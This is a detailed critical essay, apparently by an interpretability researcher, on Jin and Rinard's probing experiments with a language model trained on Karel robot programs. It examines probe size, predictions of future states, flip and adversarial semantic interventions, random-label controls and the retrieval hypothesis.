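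The correlation supports only the conclusion that the robot's state became easier to read during the same part of training when the model learned to write correct programs. To show that one depends on the other, researchers would need several runs with different learning-rate schedules, or a way to change the represented state and see what the model writes.

### Linear probes or deeper ones

The gap between 63.2 and 82.3 bears on a long-running dispute about how large a probe should be allowed to be. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* gives the usual argument for linear probes, which is that a larger probe might solve the task itself. It also reports that non-linear probes raised accuracy in preliminary experiments but did not change the conclusions.

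The standard check, from Hewitt and Liang, is to train a second probe of the same size on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. The difference is the first probe's selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, explains that a probe with low selectivity may have exploited spurious features. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) extends the idea by comparing the selectivity of a non-linear probe with that of a linear one. If the non-linear probe is less selective, it has used its extra capacity to fit chance patterns in the data.

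*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how misleading a probe's accuracy can be without a control. It trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on activations from six language models. In a task about the colours of objects, the probe's top ten guesses included the right answer 82% to 88% of the time. With control labels, the figure was 88% to 99%, so the high scores were not evidence that the activations contained the colour.

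A larger probe can also do worse than a smaller one. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations, such as one object being left of another, in a model that matches images with text. On its measure of spatial signal, an MLP probe scored at most 0.214 in the early layers and 0.218 on a bag of words, which records the words of a sentence without their order. A linear probe scored 0.359 on the same bag of words.

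For some tracking tasks, a probe can read the state without a hidden layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained small networks to track simple states, such as whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Linear probes reached almost 100% accuracy on that task, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance. The paper repeated part of its analysis with a one-hidden-layer probe and got much the same result.

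The Karel result is less clean, and the timing of the measurement suggests one reason. Suppose that the activations contain the robot's old facing and the coming instruction as two separate pieces of information, each easy to read. A robot facing north that turns right ends up facing east, and so does a robot facing south that turns left. Swap the two turns and both robots end up facing west. A linear probe adds up a score for the old facing and a score for the instruction, and no choice of scores gets all four cases right:

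- north with turnRight and south with turnLeft must both favour east
- north with turnLeft and south with turnRight must both favour west

A linear probe could fail to read the robot's current facing even though the activations contain everything needed to work it out. Suppose the activations represent the robot's starting direction and its turn separately, and the probe adds a score for each. The robot ends up facing east if it starts north and turns right, or starts south and turns left. It ends up facing west if it starts north and turns left, or starts south and turns right. Both pairs of cases contain the same two starting directions and the same two turns, so to classify all four cases correctly, the probe's total score for east over a pair would have to be both larger and smaller than its total for west. A probe with one hidden layer can avoid this problem because it can respond to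 combinations of starting direction and turn.

In the same example, if a deeper probe succeeds by combining the old facing with the coming instruction, the probe has carried out that step of the program, and the language model may not have. The highest probe score is therefore not necessarily the best measure of what the language model's activations represent. This cannot explain the whole gap between the linear and deeper probes, however, because in the experiment with empty output grids the linear probe also did worse on the state one step back, scoring 60.5 against 82.5 for the largest probe.

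Researchers usually defend larger probes by arguing that networks may store information in non-linear forms. It is uncertain how common this is in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causally relevant variable non-linearly. It also mentions a network trained on the board game Othello, in which the first investigators found a non-linear representation of the board, though later work disputed this. Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on how the researcher describes the feature, and this may also be true of the robot's offset and facing.

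*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises an information-theoretic argument that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, so probe accuracy is uninformative without a baseline. The robot's state is such a property, since the input grids and the instructions determine it.

Researchers in causal abstraction face a similar problem. They look for a mapping between the steps of an algorithm and a network's activations, and test it by intervening on the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted mappings can align any algorithm with any network, and it reports near-perfect alignments even with randomly initialised networks. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear mappings can pick out spurious features that imitate the variable of interest, but it still recommends more expressive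 mappings, with careful checks, where simple ones fail.

In the follow-up, Jin and Rinard defend deeper probes on causal grounds. They treat a probe's size and training settings as moderators, factors that can strengthen or weaken a measured effect but do not produce it. They argue that researchers may therefore use whichever probe reveals the effect, as long as a suitable control has removed the probe's own contribution. The argument depends on whether the control is sound.

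Adding two hidden layers to the probes raised accuracy on the robot's facing after the first instruction from 46.7% to 89.1%, but on the offset only from 85.0% to 93.3%. A control therefore matters most for the facing, which is also the feature a probe could most easily compute for itself, because it needs only the starting direction and the number of left and right turns. The offset requires the layout of obstacles in each of five grids. Jin and Rinard point out that random labels would be a poor control because they destroy the step-by-step structure that a probe might be exploiting. They instead kept the programs and changed what the instructions mean.

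## Reading where the robot will be after instructions not yet written

Jin and Rinard record the network's activations before it reads the instruction it is about to write, so even a probe for the robot's current state has to predict the effect of one instruction. They also trained probes on the same activations to predict the abstract states one and two instructions after the "current" one. Greedy decoding always produces the same program from the same specification, so each of these later states has a definite value, which the interpreter can compute once the program is complete.

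For the earlier example program (turnRight, move, turnLeft, move, starting at (0,0) and facing east on an open grid), the probes would have these targets:

| Step | Instructions the network has read | Current state | One ahead | Two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0,0), south | (0,−1), south | (0,−1), east |
| 2 | turnRight | (0,−1), south | (0,−1), east | (1,−1), east (final) |
| 3 | turnRight, move | (0,−1), east | (1,−1), east (final) | none |
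| 4 | turnRight, move, turnLeft | (1,−1), east (final) | none | none |

At step 1 the network has read only the specification, but the probe for two states ahead has to predict where the robot will be after three instructions.

### The scores and the no-change guess

The table gives semantic content at the end of training. The last row is a baseline that is given the robot's true current state and predicts that it will not change.

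| | Current | One ahead | Two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| No-change guess | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

One state ahead, the guess beats all three probes. Two states ahead, only the largest probe beats the guess, by 1.7 points.

Jin and Rinard call the no-change guess the best possible prediction for anyone without information about the future. We can check this for the robot's facing by assuming the instructions are random. The facing is the same 60% of the time after one instruction and 44% of the time after two. No change is still the best guess after two instructions, since a quarter turn has a 24% chance in each direction and a half turn has an 8% chance.

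The guess loses 8.3 points between one and two states ahead, while the largest probe loses only 1.9. The authors take this to suggest that the probes do more than read the current state and repeat it. They also point out that the largest probe overtakes the guess at two states ahead. The slow decline means less for the linear probe, which loses only a point, because its score is close to what guessing would give and has little room to fall.

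### Whether the comparison is fair

The guess has a large advantage because it receives the true current state. The probe has to extract that state from the activations, and even the largest probe scores only 82.3 on it. A fairer comparison would be a guess that predicts no change from the probe's own imperfect reading of the current state.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how that guess would do. If the probe's misreadings have nothing to do with whether the state is about to change, the two accuracies multiply, and they still multiply after taking geometric means. For the largest probe this gives

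- one state ahead: 0.823 × 0.839 = 0.69
- two states ahead: 0.823 × 0.756 = 0.62

A misreading sometimes turns out right because the state later changes to match it, and allowing for that raises the estimates to roughly 72 and 67. The largest probe scored 79.2 and 77.3, well above both. The probe with one hidden layer also exceeds its estimates, by at least five points. The linear probe exceeds its estimates by only two or three points, which is too small a margin to be meaningful when the calculation is this crude.

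The first version of the experiment includes a more direct comparison of this kind, but only for the robot's facing and only with a linear probe. Jin and Rinard calculated that the best possible prediction of the future facing from the true current facing is right 62.2% of the time one state ahead and 40.7% two states ahead. They then scored the probe only on cases where a probe had also read the current facing correctly, and it was right 68.4% and 61.0% of the time. Both predictions start from a correct current facing, and the probe's lead grows from 6 points one state ahead to 20 points two ahead. Selecting those cases may favour the probe, however, because programs whose current state is easy to read may also be ones whose future is easy to read.

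So beating the no-change guess in the published table is too strict a test of whether the activations contain information about the future beyond the present state, which they very probably do.

The guess scores 83.9, but with random instructions and a quarter of moves blocked, it should score only about 80 even if the obstacle feature never changed. Either the model's programs turn and move less often than random ones, or the scoring includes steps after a program has ended, when the robot stands still. If it includes those steps, a probe could gain points just by detecting that the program is nearly over.

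### Correlations with generative accuracy

The scores for future states followed the same course during training as the score for the current state. For the probe with one hidden layer, regressing semantic content on generative accuracy over the second half of training gave an R² of 0.886 for the current state, 0.878 for one state ahead and 0.874 for two states ahead.

These correlations come from the same few checkpoints as the earlier ones and are equally weak evidence. The linear probe's R² rises from 0.904 for the current state to 0.913 and 0.923 for states further ahead, while its accuracy falls at each step. A stronger correlation evidently doesn't mean that a probe can read more of the future.

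### The destination is already in the specification

Jin and Rinard conclude from these results that the model encodes information about "what it *intends* to say ahead of its generation". In the 2023 version, they trace this idea to research on speech production, where researchers broadly agree that a speaker forms a message before putting it into words. They propose that their model works in an analogous way.

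But the specification contains the output grids, so a model that only kept a copy of where the robot has to end up, without representing a program, would already have a good deal of information about future states. A correct program's last state is the one in the output grid, and the further ahead a probe predicts, the more often its target is that last state. For a program of n instructions, the final state makes up 1/n of the targets for the current state, 1/(n − 1) of those one instruction ahead and 1/(n − 2) of those two ahead. In the four-instruction example, these shares are a quarter, a third and a half.

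The states just before the end are constrained too. Suppose the output grid shows the robot at (1,−1) facing east, on an open grid. One instruction earlier, there are four possibilities:

- it was already at (1,−1) facing east, and the last instruction was a marker instruction
- it was at (1,−1) facing north and turned right
- it was at (1,−1) facing south and turned left
- it was at (0,−1) facing east and moved

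Two instructions earlier, there are ten possible combinations of square and facing, out of 256 on the whole grid. The no-change guess ignores this constraint, and is the best prediction only without access to the output grids, which the language model has. The published comparison is therefore too easy on the probes in one respect, though too hard in another. Beating the guess shows that the activations contain information about the future, but that information could be only the destination.

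This objection applies especially to the 2023 results. The programs that the final model wrote in that version averaged 1.6 instructions, so a state one or two ahead was often the last one, which the output grid shows. That alone would make the probe's lead over the guess grow with distance.

Final states can be copied from the output grid, which may inflate the correlation between the current-state score and generative accuracy. This probably inflates the future-state correlations too, since more of their targets are final states.

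In their follow-up, Jin and Rinard raise a closely related objection to their own control experiment. A model that writes its own programs has both the starting and final grids in its input, and together these reveal something about how the instructions work.

A plan for the route would include the intermediate states as well as the destination. The program move, turnRight, move, turnLeft has the same start and finish as the example program. Two states after step 1, however, it puts the robot at (1,−1) facing south, while the example program puts it at (0,−1) facing east. A probe could not predict which of these states is correct from the robot's start and finish on this grid alone. One could test for a plan by collecting specifications that share one pair of grids but lead the model to write different programs, then checking whether the probe predicts the right route for each. The published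 averages do not separate such cases from the others.

### Forcing the model to follow the reference program

Jin and Rinard ran an additional experiment, close to this test, because greedy decoding is only one way to generate text. Other systems choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which can improve the result. If the activations predict the robot's states under the greedy program specifically, any other choice of instruction could lead to states that they did not predict.

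Jin and Rinard gave the model the full specification but replaced each instruction it would have written with the corresponding one from the reference program. They recorded the activations and robot states as the model processed these instructions, then measured semantic content as before. There was some reason to expect higher scores on the reference programs, since the model is trained to predict exactly such programs.

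Until the start of the last phase of training, the linear probe read past and future states more easily along the reference programs than along the model's own. By the end, it read every state more easily along the model's own programs. The gap was largest for the current and future states, and it grew as generative accuracy improved. The authors conjecture that a model may prefer its own greedy choices more strongly as it becomes better calibrated, and they present the whole experiment as preliminary.

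If the activations contained only the destination, the reference programs should have been at no disadvantage, because they always end at the output grid, while about 8% of the model's own programs do not. The gap therefore counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation. The activations seem better suited to the route the model takes than to another correct route between the same two grids.

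The scores on past states help separate two possible causes of the gap. Recovering those states requires no foresight, because the network has already read the instructions that led to them, on either route. The model's programs still scored higher there, probably because they are shorter and less wasteful, and that advantage would carry over to future states. Only the extra gap for current and future states might reflect anticipation.

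Even that part can be explained without a detailed plan. As Jin and Rinard point out, the reference programs are random, so when several programs fit a specification, no system could foresee all of the reference program's turns. The model's own programs, however, follow from the specification, and the model may have habits, such as preferring one order of moves and turns. A probe trained on 100,000 of the model's traces could learn those habits, then read the destination from the activations and fill in the model's usual way of getting there.

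The experiment is some evidence that the activations contain information about the instructions to come, but not that the model has settled on a program before writing it. Hiding the output grids would remove the destination, but the experiment that hid them also fed the model the reference programs, so it cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

This evidence is too weak to support the word "intends." An intention ordinarily guides what someone does next, and we cannot tell from a probe's score whether the encoded future state guides what the model writes. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard called it an open question whether the model uses its representation of the robot's world to solve the problem.

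### Later studies of looking ahead

Later studies of other models suggest that whether activations carry information about future output depends on the task. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict later tokens of general text from the activations of three models. Their accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead it was no longer clearly better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations before it starts writing carry about its activations at later tokens. This information faded quickly on text generated from a formal grammar but persisted on a path-finding task, even in models trained only on next-token prediction. Writing a Karel program resembles path-finding much more than it resembles general text, so the Karel result is consistent with these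 findings but is a poor guide to what models do when they write prose.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied this question in realistic software in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. They recorded 22,714 runs in which one of two open-weight models edited real codebases, and trained linear probes to predict whether the code would pass its tests some number of steps later. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random passing case above a random failing one, so 0.5 is chance level. For one of the models, the AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current code to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on one benchmark, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. It then levelled off just above chance out to 50 steps. Beating chance is a much weaker test than beating the no-change guess in the Karel experiment. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the code 25 steps later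 is often the same code, and a probe that detects only whether the current code passes would also beat chance. The long plateau might reflect only how hard the task is. Silva and colleagues caution that their probes do not establish that an agent uses the information when it acts.

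## Changing what the instructions mean

Jin and Rinard trained their probes on the robot's true states, so a probe may have learned the rules of Karel from its labels and applied them to something simpler in the activations.

### The syntactic record hypothesis

The simplest thing the activations could contain is a copy of the text. Under the syntactic record hypothesis, they hold the input grids and the instructions written so far, and the probe learns to execute those instructions, so all the semantics would be in the probe.

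After three instructions of the example program, the record would amount to "started at (0,0) facing east; turnRight, move, turnLeft". A probe can easily work out the facing from this by adding the right turns to the starting direction and subtracting the left ones. The offset is harder because the probe has to check the grid for obstacles, but the programs are at most 14 tokens long and the largest probe has about half a million weights, so it could plausibly learn a good approximation.

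Even a probe score of 100 cannot show that the model tracks the robot, because the model might only record the instructions while a capable probe works out the movements from them. In MIT News, Jin compares the probe to a forensics analyst who is given a pile of data and told to look for the robot's movements in it. The analyst may report the right movements after finding only the raw instructions in the pile and following them.

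### Running the same text under new rules

Jin and Rinard left the language model alone and changed the correct answers. Their procedure, which they call a semantic probing intervention, has five steps:

1. Keep the programs that the model wrote and the model states recorded while it wrote them.
2. Reassign what the instructions do, so that turnRight, for example, now turns the robot left.
3. Run every program again from the same input grids under the new rules, which gives a new trace and new abstract states.
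4. Train a new probe, with the same size and training recipe, to predict the new abstract states from the old model states.
5. Compare its semantic content with that of the original probe.

Step 3 uses the same single-step rule as before with a different interpreter:

s′ᵢ = exec_alt(aᵢ, s′ᵢ₋₁), where s′₀ = s₀

The language model wrote the instructions aᵢ and is never exposed to the new rules. Those rules are used only to determine the new probe's labels.

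If the activations contain only a record of the grids and instructions, each probe has to learn its own rules from its labels. "turnRight turns the robot left" is no harder to learn than the usual rule, so the two probes should score about the same. If the activations contain the robot's states under the original rules, the original probe can read them directly, while the new probe has to convert them into the states under the new rules and will make more mistakes. A lower score for the new probe is therefore evidence against the syntactic record hypothesis.

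The argument depends on the new rules being as easy to execute as the old ones, so Jin and Rinard set two conditions. First, the new rules may only reassign the operations that the language already has. An instruction that made the robot "jump three spaces diagonally" would break this condition, and a probe could do badly on it simply because the operation is strange. Second, the new rules must preserve how instructions combine into a program. Running the program backwards would break this condition even if each instruction kept its meaning.

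In code, an experimenter can observe the semantics directly and change them. This kind of experiment is hard to do with English, because nobody can reassign the meaning of a word and compute what every sentence would then mean. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that the design was elegant for this reason.

### Flip and adversarial semantics

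Jin and Rinard tested two ways of reassigning the instructions' meanings. The flip semantics swap the two turn instructions and leave the other three unchanged. The adversarial semantics change all five.

| Instruction in the text | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | pickMarker | pickMarker | turnRight |
| putMarker | putMarker | putMarker | turnLeft |
| turnRight | turnRight | turnLeft | move |
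| turnLeft | turnLeft | turnRight | turnRight |
| move | move | move | turnLeft |

The example program turnRight, move, turnLeft, move then has three different traces from (0,0) facing east on an open grid:

| After | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0,0), east | (0,0), east | (0,0), east |
| turnRight | (0,0), south | (0,0), north | (1,0), east |
| move | (0,−1), south | (0,1), north | (1,0), north |
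| turnLeft | (0,−1), east | (0,1), east | (1,0), east |
| move | (1,−1), east | (1,1), east | (1,0), north |

The flip trace is the original path reflected across the line of the robot's starting direction. In the adversarial trace, which has no such relation to the original, the robot takes one step and then turns back and forth on the same square, because both of the program's move instructions have become left turns.

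### Lower scores under both

The new probes scored lower in every comparison. For the robot's current state at the end of training, the semantic content was:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard also trained probes on the two states before the current one and the two after it. The next table gives the gap, which is the original score minus the score under the new rules.

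| | Two back | One back | Current | One ahead | Two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, linear | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Flip, one hidden layer | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Flip, two hidden layers | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial, linear | 8.4 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Adversarial, one hidden layer | 9.0 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Adversarial, two hidden layers | 2.3 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 11.6 |

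All 30 gaps are positive, and the adversarial gap is larger than the flip gap for every probe and every state. The authors had expected this order because, if the activations contain the original states, it should be easier for a probe to learn to reflect a path than to turn it into the unrelated path that the adversarial rules produce. They conclude that the probe's own learning cannot explain all of the semantic content they measured, and they reject the syntactic record hypothesis.

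The control also removed the misleading scores from early in training. While the model was still writing repetitive programs, a flip probe could learn their few simple traces as easily as the original probe could, so the gap was close to zero. This was guaranteed at one checkpoint, where the model answered every specification with nine pickMarkers. Flip leaves that instruction unchanged, so both probes had the same labels. Repetitive programs that contain turns are a better test of the control because flip changes the turns.

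In the same phase, however, the adversarial gap was noisy and often negative, meaning that the adversarial states were sometimes easier to predict than the true ones. Jin and Rinard attribute this to the weak relation between the two sets of rules, since some programs may be easier to trace under one set than the other. For example, when a program is made up mostly of moves, the robot's position under the original rules depends on where the obstacles are. Under the adversarial rules every move is a left turn, so the robot stays on its square and the probe can always answer "no change of position".

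### The small gap under flip

The largest probe scored 80.6 under flip and 82.3 under the original rules, a difference of 1.7 points. MIT News, using Jin's name "Bizarro World" for the altered rules, overstated this difference by describing the new probe as "unable to interpret" the model's activations.

A small gap is expected if the conversion is easy, and for the facing it is very easy. The robot faces the same way under both sets of rules after an even number of turns, and opposite ways after an odd number. In the example, the two robots face south and north after turnRight, and both face east after turnLeft. To convert the original facing into the flipped one, a probe only needs to determine whether the number of turns so far is odd, which it can do by comparing the current facing with the starting one.

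A probe with a hidden layer can make this comparison, but a linear probe cannot, for the same reason that it could not combine an old facing direction with an upcoming turn. So if the activations contain the original states, the flip gap should be largest for the linear probe. The gap is 5.9 for the linear probe, and 2.3 and 1.7 for the other two.

Obstacles make the conversion harder. If there is an obstacle at (0,1), the example program still ends at (1,−1) under the original rules. Under flip, the obstacle blocks the first move, and the robot ends at (1,0) instead of the mirror image (1,1). To get this case right, a probe needs information from the input grid as well as the original states.

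The size of the gap is a poor measure of how much of the score is due to the language model. Even a model that tracked the robot perfectly would produce almost no gap if the probe could convert its states to the new meanings without error. Only the existence of a gap is evidence, so it matters a great deal whether anything other than the model's tracking of the robot could produce one.

Flip is a fair control in one respect. Swapping the two turns gives the same result as running the original program on a mirror image of the grid and reflecting the outcome back. If the random input grids are as likely as their mirror images, the flipped task is therefore exactly as hard as the original for a probe that works only from the input grids and the instructions.

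The text also contains the output grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original rules. If the activations simply record the whole text, the original probe can copy the last state of a correct program from the output grid, while the flip probe has to reflect it and allow for obstacles. The flip probe would then do slightly worse even if the model had tracked nothing. This explanation also fits the timing. Jin and Rinard report that the gap is around zero in the middle phase of training and positive by the end. Over the same period, the share of correct programs rises from 10% to over 90%, so the output grid reveals the last state more often. In a variant of the experiment that hid the output grids, the flip gap for the current state was below half a point with all three probes. That variant also changed the programs, so it does not prove that the output grids caused the gap,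 but it makes me doubt that the flip result alone can support the conclusion.

### The large gap under the adversarial rules

The adversarial gaps are bigger, but the adversarial rules are also harder to execute. Four of the five instructions turn the robot, instead of two. If all instructions are equally likely, a probe that knows the old facing but not the next instruction can guess the new facing 60% of the time under the original rules and under flip, but only 40% of the time under the adversarial rules. To follow the adversarial robot, a probe also needs an accurate record of the marker instructions, which have no effect on the original abstract state. A blurred record would therefore lower the adversarial probe's score more than the original probe's, even if the model's semantics contributed nothing to the drop. The paper's two conditions do not rule this out, and the same researchers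 concluded in a follow-up paper that the adversarial control is flawed.

The adversarial scores for past states show that the activations almost certainly contain a syntactic record, which a probe with two hidden layers can execute well. When the largest probe predicted the state two instructions back, it scored 83.1 under the adversarial rules and 85.4 under the original ones. It could hardly have done this from the robot's original states, because putMarker and pickMarker both leave the original abstract state unchanged, but under the adversarial rules one is a left turn and the other a right turn. A probe that traces the adversarial robot this well must have access to the instructions and the layout of the grids. Whether the activations contain anything besides the syntactic record remains in dispute.

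For the largest probe, the adversarial gap grows from 2.3 points two states back to 11.6 points two states ahead. This may be because the adversarial future depends on details that the specification leaves open. The output grid shows roughly where the original robot is heading, but not whether the model will write marker instructions on the way, and under the adversarial rules each marker instruction is a turn. The growth could also be a sign that the model represents the coming route in terms of the original rules, but that explanation is more complicated.

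With one hidden layer, the probe's adversarial gap is about the same for the current and future states (12.4, 13.4 and 13.4). The authors suggest that this probe learns a single conversion from original to adversarial states and makes about the same number of errors with it however far ahead the state is. Over the same range, the gap shrinks from 10.1 to 7.5 with the linear probe and nearly doubles with two hidden layers.

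### How significant the drop is

Jin and Rinard wrote that they could reject the hypothesis by measuring a statistically significant drop. But their p-values come from regressing the gap on generative accuracy over the second half of training. A low p-value therefore means that the gap grew as the model got better at writing programs, not that the gap at the end of training is reliably above zero.

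Of the 30 regressions, 25 have a p-value below 0.05. The authors' own mark of a strong result also requires an R² of at least 50%, and 22 pass it. The failures are not scattered at random:

- With the largest probe under the adversarial rules, the gap has no significant relation to generative accuracy for the current state (R² of 25%, p = 0.169) or for either past state.
- With one hidden layer under flip, it has none for either past state.

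The significant results should also be given somewhat less weight. All 30 regressions use the same nine or so checkpoints as the earlier correlations, so they are far from independent, and the significant ones again compare two quantities that both rose over the period.

The scores under the new rules often rose too. With one hidden layer, the R² between semantic content and generative accuracy is 90.3% under flip, slightly higher than the 88.6% under the original rules. The flipped states, which there is no reason for the model to represent, became easier to read as the true ones did. This could happen if the true states were getting clearer and the probe was converting them, or if a record of the program was getting clearer and the probe was executing it. With the linear probe, the adversarial score shows no trend (R² of 0.4%).

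The test set has 10,000 specifications. Even if we count each one as a single observation, the standard error is 0.4 points for an accuracy near 80% and less than 0.6 points for the difference between two such accuracies. The 1.7-point gap is about three times that, so it probably did not come from the choice of test programs.

The calculation leaves out variation between training runs. The experiment used one language model, and the results include no measure of how much a gap changes when the researchers retrain the probe or the model from a different random start. Gaps of ten points would probably remain after retraining, but I'm not confident that every gap of one or two points would.

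### Random labels

The usual control for a probe that learns too much comes from an earlier paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). It studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control, each distinct word got a tag drawn at random from the 45 in use and kept it at every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can only get these tags right by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real tags was much weaker evidence about what ELMo's activations encode.

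Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with a hidden layer of 10 units kept its accuracy on real tags at 97.2%, while its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%. They concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than they need to be. The Karel probes, with layers of 256 and 1,024 units, are too big by that standard. Jin and Rinard argue that their control justifies probes of this size because it subtracts what the probe itself contributes.

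Random labels would not have helped test the syntactic record hypothesis. The equivalent control in Karel would give every program state a random facing, offset and obstacle feature, so no rule would lead from one state to the next. A probe that had learned to execute a syntactic record and a probe that read true states from the activations would both fail completely on these labels, so they would look equally trustworthy.

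A control task with random labels would also make the probe look better than it is. Hewitt and Liang note that the best possible score on a control task is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance on the rest. Words often recur, but a random grid of 64 squares almost never does. Every probe in the Karel experiment would therefore score near chance on random labels, and subtracting that score would barely change its apparent merit.

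The controls differ because each assumes the probe might be doing something different. Random labels measure how much a probe can memorise, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best performer on them is a pure memoriser that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. In the Karel experiment, the concern is that the probe computes the answer itself, so the alternative semantics give it something new to compute with the same instructions and grids.

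Random labels have another weakness. The control is meant to isolate the probe, but its score also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control on an untrained model with random weights, and accuracy on the random tags fell substantially with all three probing methods it compared. Jin and Rinard rely on this dependence. Their probes under the new rules have the same capacity as the originals, so if the tasks are equally hard, only the content of the activations can make one score lower than the other. The older control is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns each distinct word in a part-of-speech dataset a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang did.

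### Changed meanings in later work

*On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, Jin's 2024 doctoral thesis, presents semantic probing interventions as a general method for telling whether a model's activations encode meaning or whether a probe has inferred it from form. Other researchers seem to have taken up the finding more than the method. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), for example, cites the Karel experiment, which decoded intermediate states of execution, among studies that decode facts about programs from activations. Few studies appear to have reused the interventions directly, and the most damaging criticism of them has come from Jin and Rinard themselves.

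Changing what the instructions mean may be more practical in Karel than in an ordinary language. Each Karel instruction does something harmless on any grid, so a program still runs whatever its instructions mean. In an ordinary language, swapping "less than" and "greater than" can create a loop that never ends, and swapping multiplication and division can make a program divide by zero.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, changed meanings in a small version of C. One variant swaps the meanings of operators without changing the program text, so that "+" subtracts and "<" means "greater than". This is similar to flip. Another replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is rare in training data. The researchers gave 11 large language models a program and the formal rules of the language,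 then asked for the final values of the variables, the rules that applied at a given point, or the full trace.

Under the standard rules, the models predicted up to 90% of final states correctly. With changed meanings and more complex programs, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points, and the best system got 35% of full traces right. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on the meanings they learned in pretraining instead of following the rules they are given.

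Their experiment and the Karel one both assume that changed meanings should cause trouble for a system that has the old ones built in. But the C experiment gives the new rules to the language model itself and scores its answers, while in the Karel experiment only the probe has to handle them. A model could fail the C test because it keeps using the usual meaning of "+", or because following unfamiliar rules over many steps is hard, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which. Neither outcome would settle whether its activations contain the program's states.

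The problem that the Karel control addresses also arises in real code. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* trained probes on the activations of four code models to predict the final value of a variable in Python programs. Three of the four probes were right 2.8 to 3.7 times as often as a random guess from the whole vocabulary. A stricter baseline, which guesses among only the few values present, is right about 31% of the time. The probes were right 0.9 to 1.2 times as often as this baseline, which is compatible with no advantage. The paper concludes that for computed values the probe cannot distinguish what the model holds from what the prompt already shows.

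## Recalling stored states or working them out

The altered rules test whether the model or the probe interprets the instructions, but not where the model got the robot's states. If the model had memorised states during training, they would follow the original rules, and probes for any other rules would score lower, as they did. Jin and Rinard call this rival explanation the retrieval hypothesis, under which the whole probe score comes from the model recalling data it has already seen.

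### How a model could have seen an intermediate state

Suppose the model generates turnRight, move, turnLeft, move. If the corpus contained the program turnRight, move, that program's final grids would show the result of the longer program's first two steps. The model could match the opening of a long program to a short one it has memorized, without any rule for what each instruction does.

Jin and Rinard designed their corpus to test whether the model recalls stored states or works them out. Every training program has at least six instructions, so no training sample shows the grid produced by only the first one to five instructions of a program. They conclude that the model must infer these early states. Their follow-up paper formalizes the division as one between bound and free states.

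They call retrieval of the first five states "impossible", which is slightly too strong. The six-instruction program `turnRight, move, turnLeft, turnRight, turnLeft, turnRight` ends in the same state as `turnRight, move`, so the corpus can contain the right grid for the short program, paired with the longer one. But to use that grid, the model would have to know that the last four instructions cancel out, which is already some knowledge of what they do.

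A model is unlikely to recall grids literally at any depth, because a random grid of 64 squares almost never occurs twice. It could more plausibly remember what a whole sequence of instructions does to the robot, such as leaving it one square south of its start. If programs are sampled uniformly, each six-instruction program appears about six times in the corpus, each time with five pairs of grids, which gives about eight examples for each starting direction. The corpus would also contain about 72% of the seven-instruction programs and 23% of the eight-instruction ones.

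### Accuracy by depth

The depth of a state is the number of instructions the robot has carried out to reach it. The table gives the accuracy on the current state at the end of training, with the outputs visible and the model writing its own programs.

| Depth | Linear: facing | Linear: offset | Linear: obstacle | Two hidden layers: facing | Two hidden layers: offset | Two hidden layers: obstacle |
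|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 85.0 | 73.7 | 89.1 | 93.3 | 79.5 |
| 2 | 47.9 | 71.3 | 73.0 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 78.2 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 86.8 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| 4 | 50.5 | 61.4 | 74.8 | 87.3 | 77.3 | 79.4 |
| 5 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 76.0 | 87.1 | 74.9 | 80.4 |
| 6 | 59.9 | 60.9 | 74.6 | 87.6 | 73.6 | 80.5 |
| 7 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 74.3 | 84.3 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
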